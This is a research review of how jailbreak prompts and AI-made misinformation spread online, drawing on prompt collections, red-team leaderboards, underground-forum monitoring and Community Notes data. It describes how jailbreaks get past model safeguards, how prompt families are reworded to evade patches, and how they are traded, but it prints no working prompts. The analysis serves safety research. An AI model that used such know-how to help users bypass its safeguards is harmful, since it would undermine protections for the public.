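# How jailbreak prompts and AI-generated misinformation spread among online users

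## What jailbreaks and AI-generated misinformation are, and how spread is measured

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a written request, or prompt. Most people use them as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or as image generators. Users share jailbreak prompts and AI-generated misinformation online, and both trouble developers and platforms. Jailbreak prompts are texts written to make an AI model produce what its safety rules forbid. AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading content that people make with generative AI.

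A very large number of people could now write jailbreak prompts or make misinformation with AI. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at a briefing on 2 December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The company also says its users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States.

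### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model first learns from a vast body of text, and its developer then trains it further, partly on human judgements of its answers, to decline certain requests. Large developers usually add other safeguards around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists access controls, later monitoring of use, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Developers of image generators also set rules, commonly against sexual images of real people, and can enforce them by screening the request, the finished image or both.

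Deciding which requests to block is a matter of judgement. Anthropic wants its cybersecurity classifiers to block all help with writing malware and to allow ordinary work such as fixing known bugs. It accepts blocking some harmless borderline requests in order to catch more harmful ones. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a request was harmful.

A jailbreak gets past these layers. Many early ones relied on role-play or persuasion. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, divide a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets round the safety rules, and a payload, the forbidden request. In a universal jailbreak, the exploit works with many payloads, so a user only has to replace the request. Piet and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that work for only one request because they have little value to anyone who wants something different. They believe most jailbreaks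 in circulation are universal, but they did not count them.

Testers measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when the jailbreak is used. If the model answers 34 of 40 forbidden requests, the rate is 85%. Research groups differ on how high the rate must be, and over what range of requests, for a jailbreak to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires a rate above 75% in at least one of five areas of dangerous knowledge, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a prompt that passes may still fail in the other four.

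By that standard, safeguards in 2026 differ widely between companies. In July the research non-profit FAR.AI, where Timm and colleagues did their work, ran 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques against each of four leading models. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 500 attacks that experts assembled also produced none for those two. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,200 for the other two models.

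The zeros need careful interpretation because FAR.AI did not include methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although its experts needed more and more time to find them in some models.

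Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security start-up, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. In November 2026, the company reported that for requests about chemical weapons, this chance was 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try repeatedly, however. If attempts were independent, which they probably are not, 50 tries at 1.4% each would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Gray Swan's tests found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

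Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a set of models. Only 1,179 people succeeded. Roughly three in four failed despite the incentive of prizes, and a copy of someone else's working prompt would be useful to people like them. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks takes this into account. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the top score for ease of access, so posting a jailbreak can raise its severity even if its wording stays the same. In November, Ferreira (2026) described a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

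### AI-generated misinformation

AI-generated misinformation can be text, images, audio or video. It includes deepfakes, which show a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Many writers use "misinformation" for honest mistakes and "disinformation" for falsehoods that a person spreads knowingly. Research on spread needs a term that covers both, because the same picture can change from one to the other as people share it. For example, someone might make a fake photograph of a flooded city as a joke. A second person believes it is real and posts it as a warning. A third recognises that it is fake but posts it anyway, because it makes a political point he likes. Platforms record each share and its time, but not what the sharer believed.

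The figures for AI use also don't show how much of this content there is. Most of those 1.5 billion weekly images may be harmless, such as birthday cards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, the use of AI content in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are is limited.

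### A tool and a claim

Anyone with a copy of a jailbreak prompt can find out within a minute whether the model answers or refuses. The prompt works until the developer patches the service. A patch is any change to the model or its filters that stops a known jailbreak, and it disables the prompt for every user of that service at once. People may go on posting the text after it stops working.

A false image is a claim, and developers cannot disable it once someone has saved it. It remains effective as long as people believe or enjoy it, and viewers who are fooled get no notice that it is false.

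Popularity affects jailbreaks and misinformation differently. Developers will probably see a jailbreak that circulates widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well for this reason, so they adapted published ideas instead of copying the texts. Ordinary users can do the same when a prompt stops working, by rewording it and posting the new version. This produces a prompt family, a cluster of near-identical jailbreak prompts. Some papers call such a cluster a "jailbreak community", which is confusing because it consists of texts, not people. A popular false image also attracts fact-checkers' attention, but a correction has to reach the people who saw the image, and many of them will have moved on.

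The contrast is not exact. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no patch reaches copies on other people's computers. A post advertising a jailbreak is only a claim until a reader tries the prompt, and people can share prompts that never worked. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell when a jailbreak stopped working. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026), so one failed attempt does not establish that the developer issued a patch.

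### Routes and measures

When someone reposts an item on a platform such as X, the platform keeps a public link to the original post. When someone pastes a prompt into another group, or saves a picture and uploads it again, the platform treats it as a new post with no link to the original. Outsiders cannot see what people share in private chats.

Items can also spread without contact between one sharer and the next. A ranked list shows every visitor the same popular entries. On JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, users uploaded prompts, other users voted them up or down, and the page showed those with the most net votes first. Search engines show an item to people looking for it, while recommendation feeds reach people who are not. Researchers call it broadcast when many people get an item directly from one source, such as a ranked list, a feed or an account with millions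 of followers. Broadcast can produce a steep rise in sharing that looks much like an epidemic on a graph.

The simplest measure of spread is the first sighting, the earliest date an item appears in a researcher's collection, though the item may be older. Views count how often a platform displayed a post, and one person can account for several. Reposts count the people who shared it. Reach can be measured in views or in people, so two reach figures for the same image may not be comparable.

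A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. Its size is the number of posts in the tree, and its depth is the length of the longest chain. If 1,000 people repost directly from one celebrity, the cascade has a size of 1,001 and a depth of 1. A rumour that passes between friends could reach the same size with a depth of 15. The shape of a cascade is often uncertain. Twitter's data, for instance, linked each retweet to the original post, not to the retweet where the person saw it, so researchers had to reconstruct the tree from timing and follower lists. If people save an image and upload it again, each upload starts a new cascade, so even the largest one understates the image's reach.

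The number of adopters, or people who take up an item, is the hardest measure to get for jailbreaks. People who adopt a false image usually post it, so the number of accounts posting it is a fair substitute, but someone may use a jailbreak every day and never mention it. The developer can see this use in its traffic, but outsiders mostly cannot. Piet and colleagues wanted to test detectors against jailbreaks as they changed over time. They considered real user traffic the most accurate basis for the test but ruled it out on privacy grounds.

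A further difficulty with all of these measures is that the order in which posts appear doesn't establish who copied whom. If a jailbreak prompt appears on a forum on Monday and in a chat group on Thursday, someone in the chat group may have copied it from the forum, but both posters may instead have taken it from a website that neither mentions. The chat group may also have had the prompt for weeks, in messages that its members deleted or that the researchers never collected. Two people may even have arrived at much the same prompt separately. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for one model by shuffling known techniques with no human guidance, and when a new model comes out, many people try the known techniques on it in the same week.

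Closely matching wording helps to decide between these explanations. If two long prompts contain the same spelling mistakes, coincidence is very unlikely, though the match does not show who copied whom or whether both copied a third person. Similar pictures are weaker evidence, since two people who ask an image generator for the same news event may get similar fakes. A link, a credit to the source, or a record of one account posting in both places is better evidence than either. Experiments in which researchers control who sees what provide the best evidence. Without such evidence, an estimate of how many further sharers each sharer produces (the reproduction number, a term from epidemiology) rests on guesses about who got the item from whom.

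Researchers sometimes construct the order of events themselves. Piet and colleagues needed a day-by-day series of jailbreaks from 2023, and for part of it they drew prompts at random for each day from archived copies of JailbreakChat, with each prompt's chance of selection proportional to its net votes. This is reasonable for testing a detector, but an entry in that part of the series does not show that anyone posted or copied the prompt that day.

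### Community Notes

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections to posts, and researchers use it as a source of data on misleading posts and as a remedy to test. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. In the pilot version, X displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, but *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that contributors rated notes by people on their own political side as helpful. X then adopted a "bridging" algorithm, which treats each rating as the sum of a general average, the rater's usual generosity, the note's own helpfulness, and a term for how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's. The algorithm attributes as much of the rating as possible to the viewpoint term, so a note scores highly only if raters like it more than their politics would predict, as *Community Notes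 by X* explains. Notes that score above a fixed threshold appear to everyone. X describes this condition as "enough contributors from different points of view" rating a note helpful. Contributors can keep rating a note after it appears, and Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, point out that little earlier research covered how ratings change at that stage. Critics call the system slow, and X began a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 in response, according to a public comment that the Oversight Board (2025) received. Meta now runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in place of outside fact-checkers, as Meta's *Community Notes* explains. X gives free access to its notes, ratings and enrolment data, which makes them unusually convenient for research, but the data include only posts that some volunteer thought worth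 a note.

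## Collections of jailbreak prompts from forums, chat servers and prompt sites

Most of what people outside AI companies know about how jailbreak prompts spread comes from collecting them. Researchers copy the prompts that people post, record the date, account and place of each post, and look for patterns. They can do this without help from AI developers, and having the exact wording lets them recognise copies. But a collection includes only prompts that people posted in the places researchers searched.

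### The first large collection

The first large collection covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources and classed 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. One of the sources, JailbreakChat, has since closed, and Reddit banned another, its forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

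The researchers started with Reddit, which consists of user-run forums. They ranked these by posts that mentioned ChatGPT and settled on three. Discord consists of chat groups called servers, which people join through an invitation link. To find some, the researchers searched a public directory for servers about ChatGPT, checked the 20 with the most members, and kept the six that had a channel for collecting prompts. They added three prompt-sharing sites: AIPRM, a browser extension with a library of prompts; FlowGPT, where users upload prompts and tag them; and JailbreakChat. Two datasets that other people had already compiled made up the rest. Added up by platform, the counts of Shen and colleagues look like this:

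| Platform | Sources | All prompts | Jailbreaks | What marked a prompt as a likely jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 1,055 | 425 | The poster's tag, or any post in r/ChatGPTJailbreak |
| Discord | 6 servers | 1,106 | 469 | The poster's tag |
| Prompt-sharing sites | 3 sites | 12,763 | 509 | The poster's tag, the word "jailbreak", or any entry on JailbreakChat |
| Existing datasets | 2 datasets | 216 | 2 | The researchers' own reading |

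Most prompts entered the collection as jailbreaks because their posters had called them that. The biggest of the forums, r/ChatGPT, had about 163,500 posts in the period, and the researchers took just 176 prompts from it, all tagged as jailbreaks. They would have missed any jailbreak posted there under a different tag. Jailbreaks look so common on Reddit and so rare on the websites because the researchers kept only jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT but kept every prompt from FlowGPT. The overall jailbreak share of 9% therefore reflects how they collected prompts, not how common jailbreaks are among the prompts people share.

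Shen and colleagues checked the labels by having three people independently sort a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was 0.925, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so people largely agree on which prompts are jailbreaks. However, the check covered only prompts already in the collection, so it doesn't account for jailbreaks that nobody tagged.

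### Prompt families

The researchers compared the texts of the prompts to see which jailbreaks descended from which. They used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The distance between "cat" and "coat", for example, is 1. They converted these distances into a similarity score for every pair of prompts and linked the pairs that scored above 0.5. Of the 986,310 possible pairs among the 1,405 prompts, 0.457%, or about 4,500, were linked.

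The researchers then tried four algorithms for sorting this network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. They kept the one whose clusters had the highest modularity, a measure of how many more links fall inside clusters than expected by chance. It produced 131 clusters, or prompt families. That number depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose after looking at the spread of scores. A stricter threshold would probably have produced more and smaller families.

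Shen and colleagues call these families of prompts "jailbreak communities", a confusing label that comes from "community detection", the standard term in network science for sorting any network into clusters. The method doesn't consider whether the people who post the prompts know each other, though a reader who sees 131 communities next to 803 accounts will probably picture groups of about six acquaintances. The most widely spread family, which the paper labels "Basic", came from 39 accounts whose owners may never have communicated. One person can also post prompts that belong to several families. The real communities in the study are the Reddit forums and Discord servers, which it treats as sources.

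Comparing characters catches copying and light editing well but borrowed ideas poorly. If someone learns the trick behind a jailbreak and writes a new prompt from scratch, or translates the original into Portuguese, the result will probably fall into a different family or none. The 131 families therefore show how wordings spread, and techniques could spread more widely and faster.

Comparing prompts by meaning can also make jailbreaks hard to tell apart from harmless prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts this way, most jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts for role-playing games, since both ask the chatbot to play a character.

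### The people who post

Of the 803 accounts, 632 (79%) posted a jailbreak only once, while 28 posted over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023, joined discussions of method, and soon moved on from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the jailbreak sharing, and add that the comments under a prompt are often about whether it works at all.

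*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers 89,346 people who posted on that forum about any subject, and about 80% of them posted only once. The share among jailbreak posters is nearly the same, at 79%. The two figures come from different periods and different sets of sites, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the high share of one-time posters seems to reflect how people use forums in general more than anything particular to jailbreaking.

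The 28 persistent accounts made up 3.5% of all accounts, but at nine prompts each they posted about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of the collection. Their role in spreading jailbreaks is less clear. Some may have invented prompts, and others may have tidied up or passed on prompts they found elsewhere. A person who invented one prompt that everybody copied would count among the 632.

One person may also have several accounts. The counts of jailbreak posters for each source add up to 838, only 35 more than the 803 separate accounts, so very few account names appeared in more than one source. Perhaps few people carried prompts between platforms, but they could equally have used a different name on each. Somebody who took a prompt from Reddit and uploaded it to FlowGPT under a new name would appear in these data as two amateurs who each posted once. This is a serious gap for anyone studying how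 jailbreaks spread between platforms, because it hides the people who carry them across.

### How long families lasted

About 91% of the families were small, with fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family appeared in two sources, came from two accounts, and was seen over a span of 42 days. Large families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness explains the difference, because people share and adapt prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear.

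Part of this pattern comes from how lifetime is measured. A family's lifetime is the gap between its first and last prompt, which tends to widen as the number of prompts grows. If nobody copied anything and n prompts fell on random days over a year, the expected gap would be (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the year, or 122 days for two prompts and 292 for nine. So a large family would outlast a small one by months even if the prompts in both were equally good. Family size also affects the number of sources and accounts, since a family of two prompts can't appear in seven places.

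The observed lifetimes, 42 and 208 days, are both shorter than they would be if the dates were random, so prompts in a family bunch together in time. Copying would cause this, but so would a new model release that sent users back to their old prompts in the same week.

The collection stopped in December 2023, and two of the large families were still appearing on 17 and 18 December, so their recorded lifetimes of 123 and 204 days are minimums. The "Basic" family was last seen on 11 October 2023, after 276 days, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI's patches ended its use.

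An experiment by Shen and colleagues allows a partial test of whether better prompts spread further, although they ran it for another purpose. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and tried them on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules forbade. These prompts had an average attack success rate of 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families. With no jailbreak at all, the model answered 41% of the questions, largely because it was already willing to help with topics such as political lobbying and legal opinions.

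The gap between prompts that spread widely and prompts that mostly didn't is small, at four percentage points, but it is wider among the best performers. Two thirds of the prompts from large families had a success rate above 80%, compared with 39% of the others. Quality therefore seems to be linked to spread, but it can't fully explain it, because many good prompts didn't spread. Spread may also improve quality, since a prompt that many people use will be improved by many people.

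### Which platform came first

According to Shen and colleagues, jailbreaks generally start on Reddit or Discord and then reach other platforms. The "Basic" family first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and its variants began to appear on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach prompt-sharing sites last, on average 23 days after they were first seen on Reddit or Discord.

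These dates depend heavily on when each source begins. The first jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT in the collection date from February 2023, perhaps because users had no suitable tag before then. Three of the six Discord servers have no prompts before March. If a prompt was circulating in one of those places in January, the collection could not show it, and its apparent arrival in February would partly reflect when the data begins. The 23-day lag is an average over only the families that reached a website, and the researchers do not report how much it varied.

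Even with perfect dates, the order in which prompts appeared on different platforms would not show who copied whom. The data do not link website entries to particular Reddit posts, and some prompts may have reached the websites from X, which the researchers did not collect from directly.

The best-documented case is a family of prompts that the paper labels "Anarchy". It began on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers read the messages around these prompts and found that the family spread slowly because members were asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, so that they would escape detection. These messages are rare direct evidence of what people intended. The family was nearly at an end when it reached Reddit around 23 August, and it was last seen on 9 September.

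This is one family out of 131, so it doesn't show how common such secrecy is, but it suggests what the collection is likely to miss. The researchers could see this server only because its owners had listed it in a public directory and it was among the 20 largest about ChatGPT. People who are serious about keeping a jailbreak secret probably won't list their server. A prompt that never leaves a closed group is missing from the data, and one that leaks enters the data late, so it looks newer than it is. The average lags and lifetimes therefore describe prompts whose owners didn't mind sharing them or failed to keep them private.

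### The move to prompt-sharing sites

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, and in some months all of them. From September onwards, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues interpret this shift as a sign that people had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer both as a ready-made service on a website, while using forums increasingly for promotion.

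From September 2023, the websites category consists of FlowGPT alone, because JailbreakChat added its last prompts in May and the entries from AIPRM end in June. Three of the six Discord servers also have no prompts after September, and the Reddit data stop at the end of November. The 75% share could therefore reflect more prompts from FlowGPT or fewer from the other sources. The figures support the narrower conclusion that FlowGPT, a popular site, became the main place where these researchers found new jailbreaks.

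Where people find jailbreak prompts bears on whether the prompts spread like an infection. On a Discord server, a newcomer picks up a prompt from another member, which is at least something like contact. FlowGPT instead broadcasts prompts, since any number of visitors can take the same one from the same page without dealing with the person who wrote it. Two of the large families of prompts, both of which appeared after May 2023, were found only on FlowGPT, so a model of person-to-person transmission would have very little contact to describe in those cases.

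### What people post and what they type

Posts of jailbreak prompts are a poor guide to their use. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined 2.2 million logged chatbot conversations, some from the general public and some from hacking events and a site for sharing chats. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automatic classifier rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the chatbot's side was toxic too. By that test, about 5% of the conversations were attempts, and roughly a third of those succeeded.

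Only one of the large datasets had dates covering a long enough period to track changes. In it, the toxicity and complexity of what users typed stayed about the same, while the chatbots' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attributed the drop in toxicity to model updates. Shen and colleagues found that the jailbreaks people posted kept growing longer through 2023. The jailbreaks in their collection averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt.

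Both can be true, because the people who post prompts refine them, while most people who misbehave with a chatbot never post anything and perhaps never copy anything either. The definition used for the logs is crude. It may count a user who merely swears at the chatbot as a jailbreaker and miss a politely worded request for something dangerous. Still, these logs show no sign that ordinary users were adopting the increasingly long prompts that enthusiasts were posting.

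### Newer collections

The next attempt at systematic collection was *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), a system that monitors Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code), X and security forums. It finds likely posts by keyword, then uses a language model to filter them for relevance. Between January and May 2025 it collected 352 candidates. The researchers discarded unreadable files and merged prompts with nearly the same meaning, which left 198. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub, 8% from the security forums and none from X.

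PrompTrend did not cover FlowGPT or any similar site, so comparing its results with the 2023 figures can't show whether sharing had moved back to Discord. It is therefore unclear whether the shift of late 2023 lasted. The collection is also small. PrompTrend reports that 2,800 unique items qualified for detailed assessment but does not explain how that number fits with its final set of 198.

The researchers then tested each prompt on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in 71 reworded or disguised versions. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. Prompts from Discord succeeded most often (2.8%), followed by those from Reddit (2.1%), the forums (1.7%) and GitHub (1.3%). Gasmi and colleagues call the differences between platforms modest in practical terms.

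They also gave each prompt a score from 0 to 100, based equally on how much harm it could do, how sophisticated it was, and how much engagement it had attracted online. This is the nearest thing available to a test of whether prompts that attract more attention online are more likely to work. The correlation between the score and success was 0.318, so the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in success. Harmfulness and sophistication alone could produce a correlation of this size. The paper gives no separate figure for attention, so the result doesn't show whether attention itself is related to success.

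Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as where jailbreaks take shape before moving to slower platforms. They may be right, but their data are a snapshot. They designed their system to follow prompts across platforms and retest them after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but left both to future work. Their diagram of a jailbreak passing from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and finally to Reddit is a hypothetical example, according to its caption.

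IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* gives a more detailed account of how jailbreakers use different platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, which tracks extremists and criminals online, said people discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels. He said they also advertise on X, with links to the Discord servers, but called this last part "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

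His account covers 4chan and Telegram, which neither Shen and colleagues nor Gasmi and colleagues collected from. If jailbreaks do start on 4chan and end up for sale on Telegram, both teams collected only from the middle of the process. But he describes what each platform is for, and the article gives no counts. Showing that the stages connect would require tracing a set of prompts from 4chan to Discord to Telegram. The article's one example of a sale on Telegram involves stolen company data, not a jailbreak.

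### Underground forums

Security companies monitor the forums and channels where criminals trade, and several have reported on jailbreaks there. They sell protection against the threats they describe, so they benefit when the threats look large. They also seldom publish the underlying posts, which makes their numbers hard to check.

BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* draws on more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels, the largest such count in this section. The count includes every post that mentioned AI models or tools. Jailbreaks are one topic among several, along with uncensored models and tools for automating attacks, and the company's summary does not say how many posts concerned each. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* of June 2026 gives no total. It describes discussion of alleged jailbreaks on dark-web forums, some of it about models that Anthropic had released on 9 June,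 and offers of jailbreaks for earlier Claude models on a Telegram channel. This suggests that sellers react within days to a new release. However, ZeroFox itself calls the jailbreaks discussed on the forums "alleged", and an offer does not show that a jailbreak works.

*New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, by Emma Stevens of the security company Bitsight, covers July 2025 to July 2026 and reports jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram, in direct messages and in market-style conversations. Stevens writes that much of the earlier material was unverified and often didn't work. Her team found a forum post, up since 2023, that advertised a free ChatGPT jailbreak. Posts like that still add to tallies of jailbreak activity years after the prompt has probably stopped working on the service it was written for. Stevens also reports a move from single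 prompts to automated routines that try several models and retry when one refuses. If that continues, collections of prompt texts will capture less and less of what people share.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university group, keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched it for AI-related threads and found 97,895 between November 2022 and December 2025. Most of these are not about jailbreaks, because the keywords included general words such as "model" and "prompt", and one matching post brought in its whole thread. The researchers then used software to sort the threads by topic, and the AI topics, including jailbreaking, never passed 100 threads a month. Threads that mentioned WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers advertised to criminals as free of safety rules,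 never passed 25 a month.

That number is small compared with what the headlines suggest, although the true number is higher. When the researchers tested the software on forum sections devoted to AI, it failed to assign 44% of the threads to any topic. If it missed jailbreak threads at the same rate, the real count would be nearly twice as large, which is still small for an archive of this size.

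The researchers also read more than 3,000 of the threads. Many people asked for free access to chatbots like WormGPT, and many speculated about how such tools might change hacking. Hardly anyone described using them successfully. From 2024 interest moved to jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots, and from late 2024 forum members complained that these were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. They began sharing old, well-known jailbreaks for open-weight models, which can't be patched. In a further sample that runs to July 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

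Hughes and colleagues warn that security vendors have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". They also have leanings, as they describe their paper as critical and think much talk of AI risk is hype, so it is more persuasive when they conclude, somewhat to their own surprise, that the AI companies' safeguards are making life harder for unskilled criminals. They concede that people who use these tools well may have no reason to post about it, but argue that a forum member with a reliable method could win status and customers by showing it off. They think that if many members had one, more would have done so.

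## Platform records of AI-generated false posts

Platforms keep a fuller record of AI-generated misinformation than of jailbreak prompts. With X's public Community Notes data, researchers can look up the post each note is attached to and see how often people viewed, liked and reposted it. Two teams have used these data to compare AI-made fakes with other misleading posts, and a third has traced reposted images on Reddit.

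### AI fakes among posts with notes

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected the 94,343 notes that raters had found helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. The notes were on 82,076 posts, about half of them in English. They classified 6,024 of the posts (7.33%) as AI-generated.

The researchers gave the text of each note, rather than the post itself, to Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, and asked whether the note indicated that the post contained AI-generated content. They counted a post as AI-generated if the model answered yes for at least one of its helpful notes. The method is sensible because volunteers often explain that a picture is a deepfake and link to evidence, while software that inspects pictures directly makes many mistakes. But the label depends on what the volunteer chose to mention.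 If a volunteer wrote only that an event never happened, a post with an AI-generated picture of it probably ended up in the comparison group.

To check the labels, three trained people picked the post that seemed more likely to be AI-generated in each of 100 pairs. Their choices matched the model's labels 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the labels reflect a real difference between the posts, but it doesn't measure how many AI posts the model missed. The comparison group has about 76,000 posts, so if 2% of them were AI-generated, the true number of AI posts would be a quarter higher.

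| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an image | 54% | 43% |
| Contain a video | 33% | 26% |
| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Rated low in believability | 77% | 62% |
| Rated low in harmfulness | 38% | 28% |
| Average followers of the account | 596,000 | 882,000 |
| Average views | 2.8 million | 2.0 million |
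| Average reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 |
| Average likes | 14,320 | 9,688 |

Gemma, rather than people who saw the posts on X, also rated believability and harm, and the researchers had told it that every post was misleading. Human checkers agreed with its believability ratings 83% of the time, less often than with any of its other labels, even though they compared only posts rated low with posts rated high, which should be the easy cases. The ratings of AI-generated and other misleading posts differ mainly in the middle of the scale. In both groups, about 6% of posts scored high on believability and about 5% on harm. So AI fakes include many more implausible pictures, but convincing ones are about as common among them as among other misleading posts.

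Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that AI fakes come from smaller accounts. The accounts that posted them averaged 596,000 followers, but a few enormous accounts pull up the averages for both groups. These accounts were also about a year younger on average and less often verified. For about a third of the posts, the researchers could estimate the poster's politics from the public figures the poster followed. Accounts that posted AI fakes leaned slightly more conservative, by 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

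### How far the fakes travelled

AI fakes received 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other posts, but they also contained more videos and covered lighter subjects. To account for these differences, Drolsbach and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts where a few items score far above the rest. It estimates how the expected number of reposts changes when a post is AI-generated, holding constant the post's sentiment, believability, harmfulness, topic, media type and month of posting. It also holds constant the account's age, verification status, number of followers and number of accounts followed.

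AI-generated false posts received about 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views than comparable posts. The repost figure comes from a coefficient of 0.148 on AI generation. Because the model uses logarithms, this multiplies the expected count by e^0.148, or about 1.16. The traits in the model account for most of the original gap in views and likes but hardly any of the gap in reposts.

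The result held when the researchers dropped uncertain labels, and it grew slightly, to about 20% for reposts, when they also adjusted for whether the volunteers had ticked a box for manipulated media. Still, the type of media mattered more than whether a post used AI. Posts with a video received 46% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with an image received 30% more. Posts that Gemma rated as less believable also received more likes and views.

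The study is observational, and its authors don't claim that AI generation causes the extra reposts. A striking picture might attract reposts whether someone made it with AI or by hand, and the model's broad categories would not capture how striking it was.

### AI-made, edited and miscaptioned pictures

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) separates AI-made pictures from two older kinds of visual fake. Edited pictures are real ones that someone has altered. Miscaptioned pictures are genuine but carry a false description, such as an old video of one war presented as new footage of another.

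The team started with 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that called a post misleading. They kept notes that mentioned an image or video and whose post they could still retrieve, leaving 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. Unlike Drolsbach and colleagues, they included notes that raters never found helpful, so some of the notes may be wrong. They labeled each post by searching its note for keywords and having Gemma 3 judge the post, its media and the note together. When the two methods disagreed, they ran Gemma again and took the majority. Hand checks of 600 pairs matched the labels 87% to 95% of the time, with the lowest agreement for AI-made videos.

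Miscaptioned media made up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos. AI-made media made up 16% of the images and 13% of the videos, and edited media made up 23% and 9%. The AI shares are higher than the 7.33% that Drolsbach and colleagues found, partly because this count excludes text-only posts and its data extend a year later.

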